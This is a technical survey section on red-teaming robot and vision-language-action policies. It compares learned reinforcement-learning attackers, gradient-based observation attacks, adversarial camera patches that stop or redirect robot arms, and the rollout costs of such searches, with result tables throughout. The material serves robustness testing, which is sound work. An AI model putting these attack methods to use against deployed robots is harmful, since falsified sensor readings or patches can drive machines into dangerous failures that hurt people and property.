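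Many tests have both a starting layout and a series of moves, and a tester can use a different method for each. Humeniuk and colleagues trained a DQN for 3,000 runs and recorded the moves that caused valid failures. They then used a genetic algorithm for 1,000 runs to vary the cars' starting positions, lanes and speeds while replaying those moves. This combination found 60–70% more valid failures than a DQN that used all 4,000 runs. When they replaced the genetic algorithm with random sampling, the second stage found fewer failures, but the number of distinct kinds of failure did not change significantly.

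## Does a learned attacker beat attacks that use gradients?

Learned attackers have beaten most gradient-based attacks on simulated robots that observe up to about a hundred sensor readings, but they have failed almost completely when they had to alter images pixel by pixel. Access to the victim's weights explains only part of these results. Most gradient-based attacks are designed to change the victim's next action, whereas a learned attacker is trained on reward from the whole rollout, so the attacks being compared usually differ in goal as well as method.

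### One step or the whole rollout

Suppose an attacker can replace the victim's true sensor reading $s$ with a false reading $\hat s$ from a set $B(s)$, which contains every reading within the attack budget. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe two ways of choosing $\hat s$ with gradients. Their maximal action difference attack looks for the reading that changes the victim's action most. In its simplest form, with $\pi_v(s)$ standing for the action the victim takes after reading $s$, it solves

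$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \big\|\pi_v(\hat s)-\pi_v(s)\big\|^2$$

The critic attack looks for the reading that triggers the worst action:

$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ Q\big(s,\pi_v(\hat s)\big)$$

Here $Q$ estimates how much reward the victim will collect after taking an action in the true state. This attack accounts for future reward, but only as if the attacker stopped interfering after the current step.

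A learned attacker instead looks for a rule $\nu$ that turns every true reading into a false one and minimises the victim's total reward:

$$\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi_v(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t))$$

The answers can differ. Suppose a delivery robot drives along a corridor with open floor on its right and a stairwell on its left. At each of three steps, a false reading can make it swerve 30 degrees to the right or 10 degrees to the left. A swerve to the right lowers the robot's score by 2 points because it loses time. A single swerve to the left lowers it by only 1 point, because the robot corrects its course at the next step, but three in a row send it down the stairs.

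| Swerve | Change in the action | Cost of one swerve | Cost of three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 30° | 2 | 6 |
| Left | 10° | 1 | 100 |

The maximal action difference attack chooses the rightward option because 30 degrees is the larger change, and the critic attack chooses it because losing 2 points is worse for the robot than losing 1. Both attacks repeat this choice, and the robot loses 6 points in total. Only an attacker that optimises the whole rollout will accept the smaller loss twice to get the robot to the stairs. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) sorts the usual one-step attacks into four types and proves that each can miss the strongest attack in some situations.

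One-step losses are still common. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) attacks surgical robot policies by optimising the change to each observation independently. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025) measures the attack's effect on all the actions the victim might take instead of one sampled action, but its loss also covers only one step.

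An attacker with the victim's weights could still optimise the whole rollout. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the gradient of the victim's total reward $J$ for an attacker $\nu_\theta$ with weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_v\big(a_t\mid\nu_\theta(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

This formula closely resembles REINFORCE for a rollout-only attacker, but the logarithm contains the victim's policy. The attacker always gives the same false reading in the same state, so the randomness comes from the victim's actions. Computing the probabilities of those actions requires the victim's weights. The formula needs no derivatives of the simulator.

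### Attacks on joint readings

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train attackers that falsify the sensor readings of four simulated robots in MuJoCo: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the four-legged Ant. They compared these attackers with random noise, the critic attack, the maximal action difference attack and two others:

- **Robust Sarsa** is a critic attack that trains its own $Q$ from the victim's rollouts. It also trains $Q$ to vary little when the action changes slightly, so that its gradient gives a more dependable direction.
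- **Snooping** trains a surrogate to imitate the victim from 100 recorded episodes, then runs the maximal action difference attack on the surrogate. It uses gradients but not the victim's weights.

The table shows the victim's average reward over 50 episodes, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Critic | Largest action change | Snooping | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
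|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 2,234 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 2,786 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 3,668 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 1,637 | 489 | −660 |

Optimising the whole rollout can make an attack more damaging. Robust Sarsa made the Ant and HalfCheetah stop moving, which left them with a small positive reward. The learned attacker made them run in the wrong direction, which made their rewards negative.

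This comparison is fair in several respects, since all the attacks altered the same readings within the same budget and the study scored them by the same reward. But for each victim, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 learned attackers with different settings and reported the strongest, while they chose Robust Sarsa's result from only 30 versions. This difference could explain the modest gaps on Hopper and Walker2d, but it is less likely to explain the gaps of more than 1,100 points on Ant and HalfCheetah.

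The critic attack was also a weak baseline. PPO's value network rates states, not actions, and the 2020 paper points out that an attack that lowers this rating finds a false reading that makes the state look bad, which may not lead the policy to choose a bad action. That probably explains why the critic attack did less damage than random noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

The study's appendix covers 28 victims, including some with memory and some that had trained against a learned attacker. The learned attacker was the strongest attack on 23 of them, and Robust Sarsa was the strongest on the other five. A perfect learned attacker would never do worse than Robust Sarsa, because it could produce the same false readings, so its training must have fallen short in those five cases, even after a search over many settings. A tester who has the victim's weights should therefore run both attacks.

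### Letting gradients do part of the work

Sun and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with gradients in a method called PA-AD. A learned "director" chooses how the victim's behaviour should change. An "actor", which is not learned, then uses the victim's gradients to find a false observation that pushes the behaviour that way. In an Atari game, the director picks one of at most 18 joystick actions, and the actor adjusts the pixels until the victim chooses it. For a robot, the director proposes a target action, and the actor brings the victim's action as close to it as the budget allows.

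This division makes the learning problem smaller because the director chooses among only a few actions, while a pure learned attacker has to choose a value for every pixel. The director still receives its reward from the whole rollout. Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director, paired with an actor that solves its part exactly, produces the strongest attack within the budget.

In the next table, the one-step column gives the strongest result among the gradient-based attacks they tested.

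| Task | What the victim observes | No attack | Best one-step attack | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 numbers | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 numbers | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 numbers | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 numbers | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Pong | Image | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | Image | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
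| RoadRunner | Image | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |

PA-AD lowered the robots' reward by 476 points more than the pure learned attacker on Hopper, 282 more on Walker2d and 1,708 more on Ant, but the pure learned attacker did better on HalfCheetah. PA-AD's largest gain was on Ant, which has by far the most sensor readings.

On images, the pure learned attacker was hardly better than random noise. One-step gradient attacks beat it in all 13 combinations of game and victim that Sun and colleagues tested. Both learned methods trained for the same number of steps, and the pure attacker might have improved with longer training. Planning ahead helps an attacker little if it cannot find an effective change to the image.

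These image results are better evidence about the difficulty of the search than about attacks on real cameras. The budget in Pong was 0.0002 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about a twentieth of the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store. A change that small works only if the attacker can alter the numbers after the software has converted the image. The games also differ from robot tasks, though an attacker faces the same problem of too many pixels when a robot sees through a camera.

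*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* uses gradients to identify which sensor readings matter most and a learned attacker to set how much to change them. Like PA-AD, it requires the victim's weights.

### Surrogate gradients on a real robot

An attacker without the victim's weights can compute gradients on a surrogate instead. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested this on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. Their attacker starts from recordings of normal, safe driving and builds three models:

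1. A surrogate policy $\tilde\pi$ learns to drive by practising in a similar environment.
2. A danger score $\hat c$ learns to tell states in the safe recordings from states that the surrogate reaches while practising.
3. A prediction model $f$ learns from the recordings how an action changes the next observation.

At each step, the attack adjusts the observation $o_t$ by a small amount $\delta$ so that the surrogate's action leads to a dangerous predicted state:

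$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \hat c\Big(f\big(o_t,\ \tilde\pi(o_t+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

The program then passes the altered observation to the real victim. The search computes gradients only through the attacker's own models and never queries the victim. Like the one-step attacks above, it looks only one step ahead, but its objective is danger rather than the largest change in action.

Each trial lasted up to 300 steps. The table gives results at a budget of $\epsilon=0.1$.

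| What the attack maximises | Source of the gradients | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted danger | Surrogate | 17 of 19 |
| Change in action (two versions) | Surrogate | 10 of 25 |
| Predicted danger | Victim | 5 of 5 |
| Change in action | Victim | 5 of 5 |
| Cost predicted by the victim's critic | Victim's critic | 3 of 10 |
| Nothing (random noise) | None | 0 of 5 |

The objective made a large difference when the gradients came from the surrogate. In one case it also mattered more than access to the victim's networks, since an attack that used the victim's own critic did worse than one without such access. Fan and colleagues found that the critic's output barely changed within the budget, so its gradient mainly made the robot slow down.

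The study also reports that an attack using the victim's gradients drove the robot off the track in nine of nine runs, while random noise did so in none of nine. Those runs used twice the budget, $\epsilon=0.2$, so they cannot establish that victim gradients work better than the surrogate, which succeeded in 17 of 19 runs. At the same budget, the results were 17 of 19 and 5 of 5, and five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

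Random noise also performed better relative to the attack in simulation than on the track. Fan and colleagues tested 15 combinations of task and budget, and random noise caused more safety violations than their attack in three of them. On the real robot, the attack altered 130 numbers, nearly all of them features that a neural network had extracted from the camera image. It therefore assumes that the attacker has access to the robot's software. A deceptive object in front of the camera might not produce the same numbers.

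Fan and colleagues did not test an attacker trained by reinforcement learning on the victim's rollouts, so their results don't show whether surrogate gradients would beat one. They do show that withholding a robot's weights offers little protection if an attacker has recordings of its normal behaviour. In simulation, recordings of a different policy doing the same task worked about as well as recordings of the victim.

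### Patches that stop a robot arm

Much of the work on gradient-based attacks against VLAs concerns patches, which are pictures that the attacker places in the camera's view. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of the same patch attack with and without access to the victim's gradients. The attacker picks a target action, such as staying still, and looks for one patch that triggers that action across many recorded camera images.

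DURA searches with a diffusion model, a network that generates natural-looking pictures, and alters a picture's compressed internal code instead of its individual pixels. If it has access to the victim's weights, it computes how the code affects the victim's action. Otherwise, it creates many random variations of the code, records the action the victim predicts for each, and moves towards the variations whose actions came closest to the target. This is the log-derivative estimate that REINFORCE uses, applied to single predictions instead of rollouts.

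Han and colleagues compared DURA with TMA, which optimises pixels directly, and adapted TMA to work from queries as well. The table shows average failure rates across the four LIBERO suites.

| Patch | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 23.5% |
| Ordinary picture | 20.8% | 39.5% |
| TMA with gradients | 58.0% | 99.8% |
| TMA with queries | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| DURA with gradients | 100% | 100% |
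| DURA with queries | 100% | 86.0% |

This is a good test of what gradients contribute, because each method had the same goal, input and victim with and without them. Without gradients, TMA's score on OpenVLA fell by 57.5 points, leaving it barely more effective than an ordinary picture. DURA's score fell by only 14 points on OpenVLA and did not change on π0-FAST, although both π0-FAST scores were 100%, which could hide a difference. Searching among natural pictures made up for most of the missing information, much as PA-AD's smaller set of choices made learning easier.

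DURA's default budget is 100 updates with 2,048 queries each, or 204,800 queries per patch. Each query is a single prediction, not a rollout, so an attacker that sees only whether the robot succeeded could not use this method.

A one-step loss works well here because the target behavior is staying still. A robot that stays still at every step never finishes its task, so the attacker doesn't need to plan ahead. The results therefore provide little evidence about attacks whose effect depends on timing, such as knocking a walking robot off balance.

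Comparing these figures with SABER's 20.6-point drop in success would also be misleading. SABER edits the instruction, subtracts the robot's normal failures and must handle tasks it has not tried. Han and colleagues alter the image, include failures that would have happened without a patch, and optimise each patch before testing it. The gap between the two results reflects all of these differences, so it cannot show whether gradients or reinforcement learning works better.

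### Using gradients and rollouts together

Making a robot complete a different task is harder than stopping it, and a one-step loss is less reliable for this goal. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The usual attack records the robot doing the attacker's task, then changes the image so that the victim imitates the recorded actions under the user's original instruction. But small errors soon take the robot into situations the recording does not cover. In one scene, three attacks matched the recorded actions more closely than the paper's method did, yet all three failed when the robot ran.

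Their method, TRACO, alternates between rollouts and gradient updates:

1. It runs the robot under the current attack and records the situations it reaches.
2. It compares the robot's path with a successful run of the attacker's task to find where progress stopped.
3. It asks the victim what it would do at that point, and at earlier points, if it had received the attacker's instruction.
4. It uses the victim's gradients to bring the attacked actions closer to those answers, then runs the robot again.

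The paper calls this closed-loop optimisation, but it is a white-box method. It requires the victim's weights and gradients, permission to query the victim with any instruction, and repeated rollouts. It does not require derivatives of the simulator, because the loss compares actions in situations the robot has already reached.

With small changes across the whole image, TRACO completed the attacker's task in 85.2% of rollouts on LIBERO, compared with 46.9% for the attack based on fixed recordings. In scene layouts that neither method had used during optimisation, the rates were 75.9% and 43.2%. The gain was smaller for patches, from 46.6% to 53.5%, and TRACO's patches did slightly worse against one of the five victims. On a real arm, a printed TRACO patch worked in 8 of 15 trials and a patch from the fixed-recording attack worked in 4 of 15. If the two patches were equally good, a gap that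 large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

TRACO and the older attack both had access to the weights and worked within the same limits on the image, so most of the improvement in simulation probably comes from TRACO's rollouts. The rollouts also saved time. When altering the whole image against one VLA, TRACO used about 50 rollouts per task and took 89 minutes, while the older attack took 396 minutes because it needed many more gradient updates. For a tester who has the weights, a few dozen rollouts can therefore make a gradient-based attack much stronger without any reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues did not compare TRACO with a learned attacker.

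### Differentiating the simulator

None of the attacks above computes gradients through a physics simulator. Fan and colleagues come closest, with a learned model that predicts one step ahead. A differentiable simulator, which supplies derivatives of its physics, could in principle be used to calculate how a small change in a sensor reading affects a fall 200 steps later, but physical contact makes these derivatives unreliable.

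Suh and colleagues illustrate one problem with exact gradients using a ball thrown at a hinged bar. The farther from the hinge the ball strikes, the more it turns the bar, so following the exact gradient keeps moving the aim outwards until the ball misses. Even just inside the edge, the gradient doesn't show that a throw slightly farther out would miss. When the gradient is estimated from randomly varied throws, some of them miss, so following the estimate keeps the aim away from the edge.

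Softening the contact into a steep ramp still leaves most samples off the ramp, a problem Suh and colleagues call empirical bias. If a sampled gradient is 0 in 99.9% of cases and 1,000 in the other 0.1%, the true average is 1, but a batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing only zeros.

Empirical bias can also defeat a variance-weighted mixture of simulator gradients and REINFORCE, which Onoda and colleagues write as

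$$\hat g=\alpha\,\hat g_1+(1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_0)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_0)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat g_1)}$$

Here $\hat g_1$ is the simulator's gradient and $\hat g_0$ is the REINFORCE estimate. If every sampled simulator gradient is zero, their measured variance is also zero, so $\alpha=1$ and the mixture ignores REINFORCE. To prevent this, Suh and colleagues limit the simulator's weight when the two estimates disagree too much. Onoda and colleagues test whether the simulator's gradients vary as much as expected from the scores, and use REINFORCE alone if they do not.

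Simulator designers face a related trade-off between realistic contacts and correct gradients. In *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025) found that realistic, stiff contacts gave incorrect gradients in simulators such as MuJoCo, while softer contacts made the simulated robot behave less like a real one. An attack found with soft contacts might therefore exploit a floor that gives way too easily. *Ostrich* (2026) notes that gradients through stiff contact can have the wrong sign, so an attacker following them would steady the robot it was trying to topple.

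Paulus and colleagues improve the gradients by taking smaller time steps around each contact. However, *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) points out that the extra steps take more computing time and lengthen the chain of derivatives, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. Over 200 steps, the effect of a small change becomes about 17,000 times as large if each step multiplies it by 1.05, and shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original size if each step multiplies it by 0.95.

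Some methods avoid long chains by differentiating only short stretches of a rollout. This helps when training a controller, but the simulator's gradient then no longer captures how an early nudge leads to a much later fall, which is what an attacker would want it for.

Gradients also miss the effect of contact before objects touch. While a gripper is still above a bowl, moving it slightly changes no contact force, so the gradient does not show that moving closer would matter. Paulus and colleagues address this by computing gradients as if objects began to interact at a distance, while leaving the simulated motion unchanged.

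A gradient attack on a robot with a camera also needs derivatives of the rendered image. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) explains that standard robot simulators render images with operations that have no useful derivatives. Its attack alters the surface pattern of an object, so it renders that object with a separate, differentiable program and leaves the rest of the scene to the simulator. This provides gradients from the victim's output back to the pattern, but not through the robot's later movements.

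We don't yet know how a learned attacker would compare with one that used a good differentiable simulator. A fair test would give both attackers the same victim, sensor readings, attack budget and computing time, and would include failures that depend on contact, such as dropped objects and falls.

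## How many rollouts does it take, and where does the search break down?

The number of rollouts an attacker needs to learn from rewards alone depends mainly on how often its early, nearly random attacks succeed. It also needs more rollouts when it can change more values and when the victim's behaviour is more random.

### Waiting for the first failure

If one random attack in 10,000 makes a robot fail, random search needs about 23,000 rollouts for a 90% chance of finding a failure, since $1-0.9999^{23{,}000}\approx 90\%$. A learned attacker with a sparse reward needs just as many rollouts to find its first failure, because it learns nothing until then.

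A graded reward can reduce the number of rollouts an attacker needs. Suppose the failure requires four particular choices, each from ten options. A random attack gets all four right once in 10,000 attempts. If the reward rose with every correct choice, the attacker could find them one at a time in about 40 attempts, ten for each, but few real rewards separate the steps this cleanly.

### Groups without a signal

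A GRPO group gives no learning signal when all its attacks fail or all succeed. If each attack succeeds with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ attacks with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Groups of 8 without a signal | Groups of 64 without a signal | Rollouts per useful group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | almost none | 8 |
| 5% | 66% | 4% | 24 |
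| 1% | 92% | 53% | 104 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 10,000 |

A larger group of rollouts is more likely to contain a success, but the success rate per rollout stays the same. At a 1% rate, the attacker gets about one success per 100 rollouts, whatever the group size.

*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, a common remedy for language models that discards groups without a signal and draws new ones until the batch is full. This helped the model reach the same performance sooner. However, *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the discarded rollouts still have to be generated. For a robot attacker, each one requires a complete run of the robot.

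A tester could instead add attempts one at a time until a group contains both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the average number of attempts this takes:

$$\mathbb{E}[N]=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$$

The result is about 20 attempts at a 5% success rate, 100 at 1% and 10,000 at 0.01%. These are close to the numbers in the table's last column, so changing how the attacker groups its attempts helps little when successes are rare.

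*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* saves rollouts by predicting how hard each task is and skipping those that look too easy or too hard. A robot attacker trained this way would practise mostly on tasks where the victim already fails sometimes and neglect those where the victim is most robust. Starting with worked examples, as Wu and colleagues did with SABER, instead raises the attacker's success rate.

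### The number of values to search

*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) shows how much harder it is to optimise a function from its values alone. The analysis covers convex functions, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, and assumes that each measurement contains random noise. In the next table, $d$ is the number of values the search can change and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. The last two columns give the number of steps as a multiple of what a gradient method needs, ignoring constant factors. The image has 224 by 224 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 150,528 values.

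| What the search learns at each step | Steps needed | 12 scene settings | Camera image |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Two function values with the same noise | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 12 | 150,528 |
| One noisy function value | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 144 | 23 billion |

If a gradient method needed 100 steps, a search that uses two rollouts per step would need about 1,200 steps for the scene and 15 million for the image.

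In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015) also found that methods based on function values usually need at most $d$ times as many iterations as standard gradient methods, whether or not the function is smooth.

The difference between the last two rows of the table matters for robots. In a simulator, a tester can run two attacks with the same random seed, so both face the same noise and the difference in score comes from the attacks. On a physical robot, the tester can't repeat the noise, so each rollout gives only one noisy value. Duchi and colleagues note that the gap between using one value and using two is smaller for linear functions.

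These bounds describe the hardest convex problems, so they do not predict how many rollouts a particular attack will need. An attack can need fewer if only a few of the image's values matter, or more because the attacker's score is rarely convex and a success-or-failure score is flat almost everywhere. Still, the bounds help explain why attackers do better when they have fewer choices to search, as when DURA searches among natural pictures.

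*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason for reinforcement learning's poor results on images. Its images are 84 by 84 pixels with three colour channels, so an attacker that sets every pixel has to explore about 21,000 dimensions.

### A victim that behaves differently each time

A robot model that generates its actions from random noise can fail without any attack. The one in *Learning Skills from Historical Action Trajectories* (2026) failed 24 of 2,000 clean LIBERO trials, or 1.2%.

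Even this low rate can mislead a search. If a tester tried 500 useless attacks once each on a victim that fails at random 1.2% of the time, about six would appear to work. With GRPO, about 9% of groups of eight useless attacks would contain an accidental failure. If only one attack in a group coincided with a failure, GRPO would give it an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had caused the failure. These errors average out over many groups, but that requires extra rollouts.

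Noise also means that comparing attacks takes many rollouts. If one attack succeeds 30% of the time and another 20%, a tester needs about 290 rollouts of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A learned attacker does not need to resolve every such comparison, because its updates combine evidence from many attacks.

Fixing the random seed makes simulation outcomes repeatable. But the attacker may then find an attack that works only with that seed, so the tester has to retry the attack with other seeds.

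### Hours in simulation and on hardware

Simulation is fast when the victim is a small network. Gleave and colleagues' attackers trained at roughly 700 steps per second. Wu and colleagues' clean LIBERO rollouts averaged 184 steps. At 700 steps per second, 23,000 rollouts of that length would take less than two hours.

A VLA takes much longer to choose its actions. If each rollout took 30 seconds, 23,000 of them would take about 190 hours on one simulator, or six hours on 32. Failed rollouts take longer because they usually run to the time limit. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) lists limits of 220 steps for Spatial, 280 for Object, 300 for Goal and 520 for Long. Clean rollouts on Goal averaged 104 actions, so a failed rollout can take almost three times as long.

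Hardware is harder to speed up. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) collected about 100 grasping trajectories per hour with a robot arm. The table shows how long several searches would take at that rate, with simulator steps converted into rollouts of 184 steps. The last two rows indicate only the scale, because Zheng and colleagues and Gleave and colleagues mostly attacked walking robots and game players.

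| Search | Budget | Hours on one arm |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' search for scenes | 3,200 rollouts | 32 |
| Random search for a 1-in-10,000 failure | 23,000 rollouts | 230 |
| Zheng and colleagues' attackers | 5 million steps | 270 |
| Gleave and colleagues' attackers | 20 million steps | 1,090 |

Even the random search would occupy an arm for almost six 40-hour weeks, and some of the failures could damage it.

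### Rewarding exploration

One way to find a rare failure sooner is to reward the attacker for trying something new. Zheng and colleagues added a bonus to the attacker's usual score and tested four versions:

- **State coverage** rewards the attacker for leading the robot through as wide a range of states as possible.
- **Policy coverage** rewards states unlike those that any earlier version of the attacker reached.
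- **Risk** rewards the attacker for drawing the robot towards a chosen state, by default the one where it started.
- **Divergence** rewards attacks that differ from the attacker's own earlier behaviour.

For the two coverage bonuses, a state counts as new if it lies far from its nearest neighbours among the recorded states.

The attacker altered the robot's sensor readings and learned only from whether the robot completed its task. The table gives the robot's average score, which is close to 1 when it succeeds and close to 0 when it fails. The plain attacker received no bonus.

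| Task | No attack | Plain attacker | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| Humanoid standing up | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| HalfCheetah running | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Four-room maze | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Arm reaching a target | 0.99 | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
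| Average of all nine tasks | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The right bonus can greatly shorten training. In two-legged walking, the attacker with the risk bonus succeeded within 500,000 steps, while the plain attacker had achieved little after 5 million. But the risk bonus did worse than no bonus in six of the nine tasks. The attacker can collect it by holding the robot near a state that is not dangerous, which weakens its incentive to find a real failure.

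To limit this distraction, Zheng and colleagues reduced the bonus's weight whenever the attacker's real score fell. With the risk bonus, this adjustment lowered the victim's score in the four-room maze from 0.74 to 0.22. In two-legged walking, however, the best attacker trained with the adjustment left the victim with a score of 0.80, so it missed the attack found with the unadjusted risk bonus.

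A tester who does not know which bonus suits a victim may have to try all of them, which takes four times as much training. Zheng and colleagues recommend starting with policy coverage, which performed best on average. In the game You Shall Not Pass, Gleave and colleagues' attacker won by lying on the ground. An attacker trained with policy coverage and the adjusted weight instead learned to intercept the runner, and it won 84% of games, compared with 60% for the plain attacker.

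### Learning a value estimate and a world model

Huang and colleagues reduced the number of simulator steps by training models of what the attacker would otherwise have to discover by trial and error. Their method, SEBA, attacks simulated robots that see through a camera. It has four parts:

1. A value network $Q$ estimates the victim's future reward after it acts on an altered image.
2. A generator $G$ produces a small change to each image.
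3. A discriminator $D$ estimates how likely an image is to be unaltered.
4. A world model predicts the next images and rewards, so that the attacker can practise on imagined steps.

SEBA alternates between improving the value network and improving the generator. For an image $s$ and the victim's action $a$, the generator minimises

$$\lambda\,Q\big(s+G(s),a\big)-\log D\big(s+G(s)\big)$$

The first term favours changes that lower the victim's expected reward, and the second keeps the image looking natural. The gradients pass through the attacker's own networks, not the victim, and give the generator a direction in which to change each pixel, whereas plain reinforcement learning would have to try random changes.

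The next table compares the training budgets for the camera-based robots.

| Attacker | Simulator steps | Queries to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' learned attacker | 4 million | 4 million |
| PA-AD | 4 million | 4 million |
| SEBA without the world model | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| SEBA | 160,000 | 800,000 |

SEBA was also more effective. In one running task, the victim scored 859 without an attack, 272 under the learned attacker, 147 under PA-AD and less than 2 under SEBA. The attacks were about as strong without the world model, so the model's main benefit was cutting simulator steps fivefold. At 184 steps per rollout, SEBA's 160,000 steps are about 870 rollouts, which would take about nine hours on the robot arm above. Running 4 million steps would take over 200 hours.

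The world model did not reduce the number of queries to the victim, because the victim still has to choose an action for every imagined image. With a slow VLA, those queries could take up most of the time. SEBA also needs the victim's actions and a reward at every step, so it cannot learn from rollout outcomes alone. A world model trained on ordinary steps will probably be least accurate near the rare failures that the attacker most needs it to model.

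PA-AD, which uses the victim's gradients, was stronger than SEBA on the three Atari games. In Pong, PA-AD lowered the victim's score from 21 to −21, while SEBA lowered it to 3.

### Searching among recorded outcomes

RoboMD, the method of Sagar and colleagues, lets the attacker train on recorded rollouts instead of on the robot. A network converts an image and a short description of each recorded scene into 512 numbers. It learns to place scenes with the same outcome close together and scenes with different outcomes far apart.

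The attacker then uses PPO to move through this 512-dimensional space. If $u$ measures the distance to the recordings, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}\dfrac{K_{\text{fail}}}{1+u}-5N&\text{if the nearest recording is a failure}\\[2ex]-\dfrac{K_{\text{success}}}{H(1+u)}&\text{if it is a success}\end{cases}$$

$K_{\text{fail}}$ and $K_{\text{success}}$ are constants, $H$ is the length of the search, and $N$ is the number of times in a row the attacker has repeated the same choice. The reward is smaller for failures far from any recording because their outcomes are less certain.

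Training takes about 12 hours per task on one NVIDIA H100 processor. Sagar and colleagues tested the attacker by showing it pairs of scenes, one where the robot succeeded and one where it failed, and asking it to pick the failure. It was right 76–84% of the time on three tasks. GPT-4o with five worked examples averaged 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Predictions were less reliable for conditions absent from the training data. Across 21 such variations, accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% depending on the task. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 rollouts and the recordings contain nothing like it, the attacker cannot learn about it, however many virtual attempts it makes. Some points in the space match no possible scene, so the tester still has to confirm a predicted failure on the robot.

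### Predicting failures from edited images

Majumdar and colleagues predict how a robot will cope with new conditions without running it in them. Their method, RoboART, uses no reinforcement learning. The tester chooses the conditions, such as red lighting or a person near the table, and the program works as follows:

1. An image-editing model adds the condition to camera images from ordinary runs. It makes four versions of each, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.
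2. The victim's network converts each edited image into its internal representation.
3. The program measures how far this representation lies from those of ordinary images.
4. It flags the image as abnormal if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The program sets the threshold so that the share of ordinary images it flags matches the robot's normal failure rate. If the robot normally succeeds 65% of the time, the program flags about 35% of ordinary images. If it then flags 90 of 100 edited images, it predicts a 10% success rate.

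Majumdar and colleagues checked RoboART's predictions for two grasping policies under 12 conditions, in more than 500 real trials. The predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Each measurement came from only about 20 trials, so part of the difference is due to chance. For one policy, RoboART correctly predicted that raising or lowering the table would lower the success rate far more than a person standing nearby would. Changing the height by a few centimetres reduced the success rate from about 65% to 10%.

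RoboART needs the victim's internal representations, so it works on a closed model only if the model exposes them. It analyses only the start of each run, and it cannot detect changes that a camera does not show, such as a heavier object. The edits are also imperfect. Changing the colour of the light, for example, does not change the shadows. Because the tester chooses the conditions, RoboART can rank known concerns but will not find one the tester did not include.

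### When the search finds nothing

Whether the search was efficient or lucky, a repeatable failure within the attack budget proves that the victim has a weakness, at least in the simulator or on the robot where the failure occurred.

A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence, because the attacker may have been poor. For example, a tester who used only Zheng and colleagues' plain attacker might have approved the two-legged robot that the attacker with the risk bonus defeated under the same limit on sensor errors.

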